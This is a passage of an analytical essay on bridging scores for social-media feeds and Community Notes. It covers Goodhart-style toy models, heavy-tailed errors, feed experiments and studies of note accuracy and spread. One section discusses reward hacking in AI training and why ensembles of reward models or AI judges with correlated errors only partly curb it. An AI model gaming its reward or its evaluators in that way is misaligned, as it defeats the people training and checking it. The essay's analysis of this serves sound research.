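A small model shows which of these failures a bridging score should prevent. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose each side's approval of a post is the sum of three quantities. V is true value, meaning whatever the designer wants, such as accuracy or mutual understanding. P is partisan appeal, which is positive if the post flatters side A and negative if it flatters side B. S is shared appeal. Then

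approval from side A = V + P + S

approval from side B = V − P + S

If the bridging score is the lower of the two, it equals V + S − |P|, where |P| is the absolute value of P. A post with V = 1, P = 3 and S = 0 gets 4 from side A and −2 from side B, so it scores −2. Removing the partisan appeal would raise its score to 1. Anyone trying to raise the score therefore has a reason to bring P to zero, as the designer hoped.

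But without any partisan appeal, a post with V = 2 and S = 0 gets an approval of 2 from each side, and so does a post with V = 0 and S = 2. No formula that uses only approvals can distinguish them.

The Community Notes score fits into the same model. If we ignore the penalties and raters on the two sides are equally far from neutral, the note intercept is the average of the two sides' approval, or V + S. P therefore does not affect it, whereas the minimum penalises P.

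Now suppose V, P and S vary independently from post to post, each following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. Let their variances be 1, 4 and 1, so that posts differ more in partisan appeal than in true value. The variance of side A's approval is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, and V contributes 1 of that. If one post gets one more unit of approval from side A than another, its true value is therefore only 1/6 of a unit higher on average. Most of the difference, 4/6 of a unit, is partisan appeal.

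With P at zero, the bridging score is V + S, which has a variance of 2. One more unit of score now predicts half a unit of true value, three times as much as before.

Real posts wouldn't all have P at zero, but selecting for high scores pushes them in that direction. In the model, the average size of P is about 1.6 among all posts and about 0.4 among posts with a bridging score of 4. We can also compare the rankings by asking how much true value the top 1% of posts have on average:

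| Posts ranked by | Average V in the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Side A's approval | 1.09 |
| Lower of the two sides' approval | 1.70 |
| Average of the two sides' approval | 1.88 |
| V itself | 2.67 |

Combining the two sides by average or by minimum does much better than using side A alone. The average does slightly better than the minimum because the minimum rejects some valuable posts for their partisan appeal. A designer who thinks partisan appeal is harmful in itself might still prefer the minimum.

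### What a skilled optimiser does to the model

If some creators learn what pleases everyone while others carry on as usual, posts will differ much more in shared appeal. We can represent this by raising the variance of S from 1 to 4. The variance of side A's approval then rises to 9 and, with P at zero, the variance of the bridging score rises to 5. An extra unit of approval from side A now predicts 1/9 of a unit of true value, and an extra unit of bridging score predicts 1/5. Bridging is still the better guide, but by a factor of 1.8 instead of 3, and shared appeal now accounts, on average, for four-fifths of any difference in score.

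These fractions apply to choosing among posts that already exist. A writer deciding how to improve a post may face a worse trade-off. Suppose an hour of fact-checking adds one unit of V and an hour of polishing adds three units of S. A writer who cares only about the score spends every hour polishing, so the score goes up and V doesn't change.

Fake accounts weaken a bridging score's resistance to partisan appeal. If a quarter of the raters on side B really belong to side A, the measured approval from side B is three-quarters of (V − P + S) plus a quarter of (V + P + S), which comes to V + S − P/2. Under the minimum, a post that favours side A then loses only P/2 for its partisan appeal instead of P. Under the average of the two sides, partisan appeal adds P/4 to the score instead of cancelling out. The model's result that partisan appeal doesn't raise the score therefore depends on knowing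 which side raters are on.

It also depends on V and S being independent, which may be too generous. Some truths are unwelcome to everyone, and leaving them out makes a post more pleasant and less valuable. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula that allows for this. For normal variables, when the proxy is very high, each further unit of it predicts

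(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

units of the target. Here a is the variance of the target, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Our figure of 1/5 comes from a = 1, b = 4 and c = 0. If c is −1 instead, the result is zero, and a higher bridging score predicts no extra value. If c is −1.5, the result is −1/4, and the posts with the highest scores are worse than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that pushing up the proxy keeps raising the target as long as the target varies more than the error does. A skilled optimiser who increases the variety of shared appeal can break that condition.

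A more basic assumption is that both sides get the same V from a post. Manheim points out that when committee members have incompatible goals, there may be no measure that suits them all. If the two sides want different things from political discussion, a bridging score may find a compromise that neither side values much.

### Why extreme scores may be the least informative

With normal distributions, testing more drafts still increases V. Suppose V and S have their original variances, and a writer whose drafts have no partisan appeal publishes the one with the highest score. The highest-scoring of 10 drafts has, on average, 1.09 units each of V and S. The highest-scoring of 1,000 has 2.29 units of each, so half the gain in score is real and half is spurious.

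This happens because extreme values of a normal variable are so rare. A very high total usually comes from V and S both being fairly high, which is much more likely than either being enormous. But some quantities have a heavy tail, which means that extreme values are uncommon but still far more common than in a normal distribution. Wealth, unlike height, is one of these, since some people are many thousands of times as rich as the average person. When one part of a sum has a heavy tail, a very high total usually comes almost entirely from that part.

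Suppose that one post in 1,000 is a hit, with ten extra units of shared appeal that have nothing to do with its value. Perhaps it has an irresistible photograph. With P at zero and the original variances otherwise, this is how much true value posts have on average above various scores:

| Bridging score above | Average V without hits | Average V with hits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.45 |
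| 8 | 4.12 | 0.11 |

A stricter threshold selects better posts when there are no hits, but when there are, raising the threshold from 3 to 8 loses nearly all the benefit, because almost every post above 8 is a hit. A designer might not notice this danger in advance, because the hits only reduce the correlation between score and value across all posts from 0.71 to 0.69.

In this example, average V starts to rise again once the threshold passes about 6.5, and it is back to 0.56 among items scoring above 10. Every hit is the same size, so a stricter threshold begins to pick out the better hits. With a true heavy tail there is always some chance of a bigger hit, so average V may never recover. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for a proxy that is the sum of true value and error. Under its assumptions, as the threshold rises without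 limit, the average value of the items whose proxy exceeds it falls back to the average of all items.

The proof assumes that value and error are independent and that value has a finite average. The error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail. Roughly, this means that if two independent errors add up to something huge, it is almost certainly because one of them was huge. The error's tail must also be heavier than the value's by a clear margin. Kwa and colleagues also proved a converse. If the error has a sufficiently light tail, as a normal error does, and is independent of a value with no upper limit, then the average value of the selected items rises without limit.

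"Catastrophic" may be too strong a word, because under the independence assumption, extreme selection can waste effort but can't make the average value worse than it was at the start. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post about the same mathematics, objected to the word because getting no benefit isn't very bad. The reply was that the word came from "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for a model losing an old skill while learning a new one.

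Another commenter found independence implausible because proxies usually fail by behaving differently in unfamiliar situations. Kwa and colleagues accept that the assumption seems not to hold in practice. They also describe a case in which dependence causes trouble without any heavy tail. Suppose mediocre items have large, normally distributed errors and very good and very bad items have none. Extreme scores then go almost entirely to mediocre items with large positive errors, and the average value of the top-scoring items stays modest however high the threshold. In bridging, plain, careful posts could lose to crowd-pleasing posts of mixed quality.

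Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic effect. An approval rate can't exceed 100%, so a score based on the minimum of two approval rates is safe from the theorem in its strict form. So is a score based on Community Notes ratings, which run from 0 to 1. A feed that counted likes from the less enthusiastic side would have no upper limit, and a few posts with enormous audiences could dominate it, which is a good reason to use rates instead of counts. But an upper limit doesn't separate V from S either, because valuable posts and charming ones would both cluster just below 100%.

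A feed may also select too strictly for even a highly correlated score to be reliable. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied heavy-tailed errors that follow a power law. When the target is bounded, its average first rises and then falls as selection gets stricter. By their rough guide, if the proxy and target have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top 49% may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that chose 100 posts from 10,000 candidates would be selecting the top 1%, and no bridging score is likely to track mutual understanding that closely. The guide doesn't apply to normal errors, for which El-Mhamdi and Hoang found only a very weak Goodhart effect, so the shape of the tail matters more than the correlation.

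They also found a worse case, in which the thickness of the error's tail depends on the item's value. Extreme selection then favours the items whose errors have the thickest tail. If false but comforting stories are the most likely to become huge hits with both sides, they will fill the top of the ranking, and harder selection will make the feed worse.

Ranking can create such errors by changing users' tastes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose designer underestimates how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 settings, the designer's measure had a 0.8 correlation with the true goal. The setting that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539. It was a toy simulation, but it shows why tests on old data might not predict a new ranking's effects.

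### Would more judges help?

AI developers often train a model using a second model, called a reward model, that predicts how much people would like an answer. One defence against reward hacking is to take the average or minimum score from several reward models, much as a bridging score combines approval from different groups of people.

Both methods work by letting one judge make up for another's mistakes, so they help only if the judges' errors are different. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the average of several judges. If J judges have equally large errors, and ρ is the average correlation between those errors, then the panel is worth

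J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. When ρ is 0.2, a panel of 1,000 judges is worth only about five. This is why a large number of raters on one side can't replace even a modest number on the other.

Bridging benefits from using opposed judges, who are better than independent ones because their errors partly cancel. In our model, side A's error is P + S and side B's is −P + S. With the original variances, the correlation between these errors is −0.6, so by the formula the two sides are equivalent to 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 independent judges. When a skilled optimiser raises the variance of S, the shared appeal, to 4, the correlation rises to zero and the two sides are equivalent to only two independent judges. If S varies still more, they are equivalent to fewer than two.

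Reward models have no such natural opposition. They often learn from similar data, and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that combining them reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because they all make some of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

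Human raters' errors may be less correlated than those of language models. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3, while those between three language models' errors averaged 0.77. The Diverse Approval feed used one language model instead of human raters to estimate how both parties would react, so any mistake it made about what people find valuable could affect both estimates. Using better models might not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more errors in common.

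Even the average correlation can understate how often judges all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all failed on the same 3.3% of questions in one test. A standard statistical model that used their average correlation predicted 0.11%. Someone searching for high scores is looking for these shared failures.

Afrin and Shihab prove that we can't determine the size of the shared error from the judges' scores. In our model, this is because we can subtract some amount from each post's V and add the same amount to its S without changing any approval from either side, although the posts are then less valuable. We can learn about P from the gap between the sides, but not about how V + S divides into V and S, so a post that everyone likes equally could be excellent or merely charming.

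To separate the two, a designer needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as professional fact-checks or a test of what readers learned. But if the designer treats one fact-checker's verdicts as the truth, the fact-checker's mistakes will look like errors shared by all the raters. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend using two outside checks, preferably of different kinds, whose errors are unrelated.

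### Do opposed raters cancel each other's bias?

Supporters of bridging have a good reply to much of this. They can say that bias is the main flaw in people's political judgements, and that opposed raters are biased in opposite directions. A Democrat will notice flaws in a Republican's argument that other Republicans miss, and vice versa. If a note survives scrutiny from both sides, the most likely explanation is that it is sound.

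An invented example shows how strong the argument can be. Suppose half of all notes are sound, and each side approves of 80% of them. Half of the unsound notes favour one side and half favour the other. Each side approves of 80% of the unsound notes that favour it and 10% of those that favour the other side. Assume also that the two sides decide independently within each kind of note.

Approval from both sides is much better evidence that a note is sound than approval from one side. If we know only that side A approved a note, there is a 64% chance that it is sound, because side A approves 80% of sound notes and 45% of unsound ones. If both sides approved it, the chance is 89%, because both approve 64% of sound notes and only 8% of unsound ones.

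The argument assumes that raters respond partly to quality, that they rate honestly and independently, and that the two sides make different mistakes. The last assumption fails when both sides hold the same mistaken belief. Even if they are honest, attentive and opposed on everything else, they will not correct each other about it.

Now suppose that some unsound notes in the example repeat a falsehood that both sides accept, so each side approves of 80% of them. If these make up a tenth of unsound notes, a note approved by both sides has an 82% chance of being sound. If they make up half, the chance is 64%, the same as side A's approval alone gave us at the start. If they make up all of them, the chance is 50%, and approval from both sides no longer helps us tell sound notes from unsound ones. People who want to get unsound notes shown have a reason to increase the share that repeat shared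 falsehoods, because notes that appeal to only one side mostly fail.

Recruiting more raters on both sides wouldn't help, since it would only measure V + S more precisely. The problem also affects good notes. When a misconception is popular with both sides, their biases add up instead of cancelling. A note correcting it might score −1 (V = 2, S = −3), while a note repeating it might score 1 (V = −2, S = 3).

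The weight this argument deserves therefore depends on the subject. In the model, bridging triples the information in an extra unit of approval when P has a variance of 4 and S has a variance of 1. It would multiply the information by nine if the variance of P were 16, as it might be for posts about an election, and would add nothing if P were always zero, as it might be for posts about gardening. Opposed raters are most useful on questions where most mistakes are partisan, which are the questions bridging was designed for.

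A designer can also expose some shared mistakes by counting approval from more groups. If Democrats and Republicans share a prejudice against a minority, a post expressing it can get high approval from both parties. Counting the minority's approval as well would lower the post's minimum approval across groups. However, each added group can also block notes it dislikes for bad reasons, and no choice of groups will expose every popular mistake.

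## Does showing people bridging content do what it is meant to do?

Before asking what happens when people game a bridging score, it makes sense to check whether the items it favours do what the designer wants when nobody is gaming it. The evidence for feeds is weak. In the largest experiment, five altered feeds slightly reduced affective polarisation on average, but the one that chose posts by predicted approval from both parties had no detectable effect on its own. The evidence for Community Notes is better, although notes usually arrive after most of the harm has occurred.

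### The six-month feed experiment

Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people to find 9,386 who would keep a browser extension installed for at least a week. When a participant opened Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server and displayed the posts the server returned. The control group's posts also went through the server, which returned them unchanged, so the delay couldn't explain any difference between the groups. Participants answered a survey when they joined, and the researchers invited them to two more, just before the November 2024 election and just before the January 2025 inauguration.

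The main outcome was an index of affective polarisation that combined the usual warmth ratings with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. The researchers had committed in advance to pooling the five rankings. With the rankings pooled, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations (which they round to 0.03), enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th.

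The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other averaged about 40 degrees and fell by 1.5. Stray and colleagues put the long-run increase in the United States at about 0.6 degrees a year, so the experiment reversed roughly two and a half years of that increase. The change in the index as a whole was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would produce so large a change less than 5% of the time. The change in the warmth gap alone was not significant, as its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3 degrees to a very slight rise.

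Trust in other people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no effects on well-being, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about the other side's support for violence, in addition to finding none on empathy or news knowledge, as mentioned earlier. Empathy, which they measured partly by asking whether people found it difficult to see things from the other party's point of view, is the outcome closest to mutual understanding. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an improvement in empathy more than twice as large as the fall in polarisation.

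### Which of the five feeds were bridging?

Two of the feeds used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit, to score the wording of posts and comments. Uprank Bridging averaged six scores, for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also subtracted points for things like insults, threats, stereotyping and moral outrage. Neither feed used data on who approved of a post. The team had planned to include a nuance score but dropped it after finding that it mostly measured comment length.

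Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of a feed with posts that broke political stereotypes, for example a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. Add News inserted posts from 95 credible outlets, up to 15% of the feed. A quarter of these posts came from left-leaning sources, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from the centre.

Only Diverse Approval used a bridging score in the strict sense. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated each post from 1 to 5 for each party, and the lower rating became the post's score, as in Remesh. Posts that scored at least 3 could replace political posts in a participant's feed, with higher-scoring posts more likely to be used. Because the replacements were also political, the study didn't test whether a bridging score would bury controversial subjects. The researchers did not systematically check the model's ratings, so we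 don't know how well they matched the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats.

The table gives each feed's effect on the polarisation index, in standard deviations, and on daily time spent on X. A dagger marks statistically significant results.

| Feed | What it rewarded | Polarisation | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | Credible news from varied outlets | −0.044† | +0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Constructive wording without hostility | −0.042† | +0.48† |
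| Challenging Stereotypes | Politically surprising posts | −0.020 | +0.36† |
| Uprank Bridging | Constructive wording | −0.015 | +0.15 |
| Diverse Approval | Predicted approval from both parties | −0.011 | −0.51† |

Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation, but this doesn't show that it worked less well than the others. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.046 to +0.024, which includes both zero and the effect of Add News. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the difference between the top and bottom rows at about 1.5 standard errors, short of the roughly two needed for significance. The experiment was large enough to detect a small average effect across the five feeds but too small to rank them.

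Stray and colleagues point out that all five estimates are negative and suggest that a fairly broad set of changes might work. That is reasonable, but the estimates aren't independent, because each compares a feed with the same control group. If that group happened to become slightly more polarised for unrelated reasons, all five feeds would appear to reduce polarisation.

The experiment may also have understated what a bridging feed could do. Diverse Approval started in October, so it had been running for only about three months by the last survey. The researchers couldn't alter feeds on phones, and participants spent only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms on their desktops. On the other hand, only 53% of participants completed either of the later surveys. Treated and untreated people dropped out at similar rates, but those who stayed may not be typical. When the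 researchers left out everyone who had used X before the rankings changed, the pooled effect fell to −0.015 and was no longer significant, though that sample was also smaller.

### Time on the platforms and users' experience

In the pooled results, participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, 0.2 fewer on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that bridging content doesn't necessarily conflict with a business that depends on engagement.

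This conclusion is a poor fit for Diverse Approval, the feed closest to bridging in the strict sense. It was the only feed that reduced use of X, by about half a minute a day from an average of three minutes, and it had no significant effect on time on Facebook or Reddit. Its users also liked, shared or otherwise reacted about 0.55 fewer times a day across the three platforms, from an average of about six.

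The pooled figures may also cover fewer feeds than they appear to. They are almost identical to the figures for the two Jigsaw-based feeds alone, while a simple average of all five feeds would give an increase of only 0.13 minutes on X. The separate result for Diverse Approval is more relevant to a company deciding whether to adopt cross-partisan approval.

Participants also reported worse experiences. The researchers asked whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, been affected negatively, or seen something bad for the world. An index of the answers worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues describe this as an increase in negative experiences, although the index also covers positive ones.

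Most of the change came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, both of which put posts from unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds. Diverse Approval had no significant effect on the index. Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarisation but also the largest estimated harm to users' experience, so a designer who cares about both would have to trade one off against the other.

### Is demoting hostility a kind of bridging?

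Uprank Bridging had a significant effect only in the version that also demoted hostile posts. The difference between the two versions could easily be chance, but an earlier experiment gives some reason to take it seriously. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; a version appeared in *Science* in 2025) tested the demotion of hostile political posts by itself.

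Chenyan Jia and other researchers studied 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of them counted as polarising. After three days with an unchanged feed, some participants spent a week with these posts moved far down their feeds, while others spent it with extra ones added. Each group had its own control group. Jia told Northeastern University that the researchers had avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship.

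Demoting polarising posts cut people's exposure to them by 91% and made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party. Adding polarising posts raised exposure by 23% and made people 2.5 degrees cooler. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first effect could be as small as 0.15 degrees. But the effects went in opposite directions, as the theory predicts, which makes them harder to dismiss as chance. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few were probably giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Piccardi and colleagues ran the final survey the day after the experiment, so they could not tell how long the change lasted. They found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts.

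Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with this 2.1, but the two numbers measure different things. The 2.1 is how much warmer people felt towards the other party. The 1.5 is how much the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed, partly because they cooled towards their own.

Demoting hostility also differs from rewarding approval. Suppose a Democrat writes a polite post in favour of higher taxes on the rich. Demoting hostile posts wouldn't lower its rank, but a bridging score based on the lower of the two parties' approval would rank it low if Republicans disliked it. If someone instead writes that the politicians of both parties are crooks who deserve a beating, angry readers on both sides might love it. An approval score could promote that post even though a hostility classifier would flag it.

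Demotion also creates different incentives from ranking by approval. Unlike a writer seeking approval, a writer who wants to escape demotion only has to get below the cut-off, perhaps by replacing open insults with sly ones, and gains nothing by going further. Piccardi and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that the content of a feed can change how people feel about the other party, which the Meta experiments had left in doubt, but much less evidence that cross-partisan approval is a good way to choose that content.

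### Do notes inform the people who read them?

Wojcik and colleagues ran the most direct test of a bridging score against its target several years ago, before Twitter adopted the Community Notes algorithm. They showed random samples of Twitter users a potentially misleading tweet, either alone or with a note, and asked them whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim.

In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation, the bridging method, were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by a simple supermajority, in which at least 84% of ratings were favourable, the reduction was 22%, no better than the average for all the notes in the test. In this comparison, readers were better informed when notes were chosen for bridging rather than popularity.

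But the 41% is probably an overestimate. The researchers used this survey to choose among eight candidate algorithms, and the one that scores best on a noisy measure has usually had some luck, which is regressional Goodhart again. When they tested the chosen algorithm on 46 new notes in April 2022, the reduction was 26%. Luck may not explain the whole difference, since the April test used a lower minimum score than the one required for a note to appear in public. The December comparison also involved only 38 notes in total, so a few unusually good ones could have changed the result substantially.

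Nearly 80% of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans, yet the notes' effect on agreement with the tweet did not differ significantly by party. Some Republicans may have learned from notes they didn't much like.

The measure counts any loss of agreement as a success, so a persuasive but mistaken note on a true tweet would score well. The result also depends on the question, since notes made no significant difference when the researchers asked whether the tweet was accurate instead of whether people agreed with its claim. Wojcik and colleagues speculate that people may accept that a specific claim is wrong and still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth.

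### Are the notes accurate?

Experts can check whether notes are true, which readers' reactions can't establish. A team led by John Ayers at the University of California San Diego did this for notes on COVID-19 vaccines in a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, the team randomly sampled 205 vaccine notes from the year beginning in December 2022. The reviewers included an infectious disease doctor and a virologist, and they agreed about accuracy 96% of the time before discussing their differences.

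UC San Diego's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that 97.5% of the notes studied were judged entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. About half the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, and only 7% cited weak ones such as blogs or tabloids.

This is an excellent record, but it is hard to know how much of it is due to the bridging score, because the reviewers did not check notes that the score had rejected. The score contributed very little if 95% of those were accurate too, but a great deal if only 60% were.

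Vaccines may also have been an easy subject for accurate notes. Nimit Desai, one of the study's authors, told UC San Diego that notes typically addressed obvious misinformation. Vaccines divide Americans politically, but a contributor correcting a false claim about them can cite a large body of published research. There is often no such research to cite for a claim about what a politician meant or who started a fight at a protest. The high accuracy rate also leaves out posts that never got a note, and another author acknowledged that notes reached only a fraction of vaccine misinformation.

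### Do notes slow the spread of false posts?

In an early test on Twitter, Wojcik and colleagues randomly chose which users saw notes, and those who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post. But posts spread from person to person, so the effect on a post's total audience could be larger or smaller than the effect on each reader.

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect on whole posts. They tracked 40,078 posts for which contributors had proposed notes between March and June 2023, 6,757 of which ended up with a visible note. They compared each of these 6,757 with a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of posts whose notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the combination's history of views, likes, replies and reposts closely matched the noted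 post's history up to the moment its note appeared. They used any gap that opened afterwards as their estimate of the note's effect.

In the 48 hours after a note appeared on a post, the post gained 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than expected. Replies fell by 22% and views by only 13.5%, so notes reduced endorsements more than they reduced views.

The main worry about this method is that posts whose notes failed may have been less misleading. Slaughter and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only comparison posts with high-scoring notes and reached the same conclusions. They also reran the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier and found no effect during that hour, as a sound method should.

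Over a post's whole life, however, notes reduced reposts by only 11.6%. Together, the two percentages imply that about three-quarters of the reposts these posts would have received came before the note. Notes that appeared within 12 hours cut total reposts by about 25%, while those that took more than 47 hours cut them by 0.1%. After these late notes, posts gained 14% more views than expected, perhaps because the note drew attention to an old post. Requiring agreement from both sides may contribute to the delay.

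Other researchers have reached conflicting results. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one study that found a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts and a later analysis, by the same researchers, that found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Delay could explain some of the conflict, because a note that appears late can have a large effect on a post's later spread but little effect on the total amount of misinformation people share.

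A fall in reposts doesn't show that the bridging score chose the right notes, because a convincing note on an accurate post might reduce its reposts just as much. The case for notes depends on combining the repost evidence with the accuracy checks, which covered only one subject.

### How hard did anyone push on the scores?

All of these studies tested bridging under fairly mild pressure. People wrote the posts in the feed experiments for the platforms' ordinary rankings and had no reason to tailor them to an experimental ranking that reached at most a few thousand readers. Diverse Approval also set a low threshold, since a post needed only 3 out of 5 for each party to qualify. Stray and colleagues expect that creators would write more constructively if platforms adopted such rankings, which would increase the benefits. Creators might also learn which posts GPT-4o-mini overrates. The experiment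 could not test either possibility.

People who wrote notes in 2023 had somewhat more reason to game the score, because they wanted Helpful status and the formula was public. But they were mostly volunteers, and the studies predate the AI programs that now write notes in bulk. The results are good evidence that a bridging score can work when ordinary contributors want their notes to be seen.

A problem that appears only at high scores can go unnoticed under mild selection, as in the earlier example of posts with irresistible photographs. A feed experiment could test for this by showing some people posts that just pass the threshold and others only the highest-scoring posts, then comparing how much each group came to understand or trust the other side. Stray and colleagues compared each new ranking with the platform's own, so they could not tell whether a higher bridging score meant a better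 post.

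## What kinds of content does a bridging score favour and bury?

Even when nobody tries to game it, a bridging score favours subjects that the two sides have little to argue about. This can move political posts lower in a feed. On X, it probably helps explain why a note about a scam is about four times as likely to appear as one about immigration.

### Why harmless subjects come first

The main evidence for feeds comes from *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, in which Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They found that a simple bridging rule can raise the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but can also push down links about controversial topics. "Censors" is a strong word for this, since the rule removes nothing, but hardly anyone reads a link that ranks low enough in a feed.

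The drop in political content may partly explain the rise in website quality. If low-quality websites publish mostly about politics, a ranking that removes politics will also remove most of those websites. The average quality of the remaining websites then rises, even if the ranking doesn't favour good political articles over bad ones. To rule this out, you would have to compare the quality of high-ranked and low-ranked links on the same topic.

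An invented example shows how political posts drop out of a feed ranked by bridging score. The feed has six posts on two topics, and the two sides are the same size. Each post's bridging score is the lower of the two sides' like rates.

| Post | Side A likes | Side B likes | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening: a photo of tomatoes | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Gardening: a pruning guide | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
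| Gardening: an advert for a hose | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Immigration: a fair account of both sides' reasons | 4% | 3% | 3.5% | 3% |
| Immigration: an attack on side B | 16% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Immigration: an attack on side A | 0% | 15% | 7.5% | 0% |

If the feed has room for two posts, ranking by average likes selects the two attacks, while ranking by bridging score selects the tomato post and the pruning guide. Neither method selects the fair account. The bridging score ranks it below the hose advert because nobody objects to the advert.

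This feed removed the insults and raised the average bridging score of the posts on display from 0% to 6.5% by dropping immigration altogether. Its designer could report this as a great success, but neither side has learned anything about the other's views on immigration. In the original proposal, Ovadya also asked for positive interactions on divisive topics, which posts about tomatoes don't provide.

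### Ranking within topics

Milli and colleagues suggest making bridging "topic-aware" when a ranking covers many topics and the designer wants to keep them all represented. One way is to compare each post with others on the same topic. In the invented feed, the average bridging score is 6% for gardening and 1% for immigration. After we subtract these averages, the fair account scores +2, the tomatoes +1, the pruning guide 0, and the advert and both attacks −1. The feed now shows the fair account and the tomatoes. Keeping immigration in the feed lowers the average bridging score of the posts shown by 1.5 percentage points, to 5%.

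Some evidence suggests that bridging can work on political content that competes only with other political content. Comments under a post mostly share its subject, so ranking them is already close to ranking within a topic. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), Meta added "diverse engagement" to its comment ranking in 2021, after internal experiments in which it favoured comments that drew positive reactions from different kinds of users. Polarising content and views of bullying comments both fell. Users also described comments on political topics that did well on this measure as "healthier". Meta was testing its own product, but the results fit the idea that the problem comes from ranking politics against subjects like gardening.

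The Diverse Approval feed that Stray and colleagues tested avoided the comparison by replacing political posts only with other political posts.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a topic. A story about a school library withdrawing a novel could go under education, free speech or religion, and its rank would depend on the choice. Broad topics also bring back the original problem on a smaller scale. Within immigration, a photo of new citizens taking their oath will probably beat a report on deportations, for the same reason the tomatoes beat the fair account. Narrower topics help, but only up to a point. If every post had its own topic, each post's score would equal its topic's average, and the posts could not be ranked.

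Subtracting the average also rewards a post for being less bad than others on the same subject. If every post on a subject is an insult, the mildest insult gets a good score. And the designer has to decide how much of the feed each topic should fill. Diverse Approval kept the existing amount of politics, which avoids an awkward editorial decision but preserves whatever amount engagement-based ranking had produced.

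Another approach protects groups of people, which avoids having to define topics. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) adds a condition called justified representation to the ranking of comments. For a set of eight comments, the condition requires that if at least an eighth of the participants all approve of some comment, at least one of them must approve of a comment in the set. The top eight comments by diverse approval failed this condition on one question that people had answered through Remesh and met it on another. The unconstrained set scored only 2–5% higher than a set chosen to meet the condition.

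That has little downside, but the guarantee is fairly weak. It is met as long as one member of a group has a comment they approve of, even if nearly everyone else in the group has none. The test also used answers to a single question, so the ranking could not shift attention to other topics.

### Which notes get through?

All notes face the same basic test, whatever their subject. Of the 1.85 million notes in the January 2025 data that Selvam and colleagues used, only 7.9% had Helpful status. Another 88.1% were labelled Needs More Ratings, including some that had plenty of ratings but too little agreement.

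A note's chance of being published depends heavily on its subject. *Two Fault Lines* sorts notes by keyword in data from June 2026, when X had published 10.85% of the 2.33 million notes with enough ratings to analyse. The rate was higher for notes about scams (27.2%), which people on the left and right both dislike, and cryptocurrency (22.2%). It was lower for elections (7.4%), immigration (6.7%) and Israel and Gaza (6.3%). Among published notes, "scam", "giveaway" and "airdrop" (a handout of free cryptocurrency) were some of the words most typical of notes that hardly divided raters.

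The same pattern appears around elections in several countries. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared election notes with all notes from the same period, from a month before each vote to a week after it.

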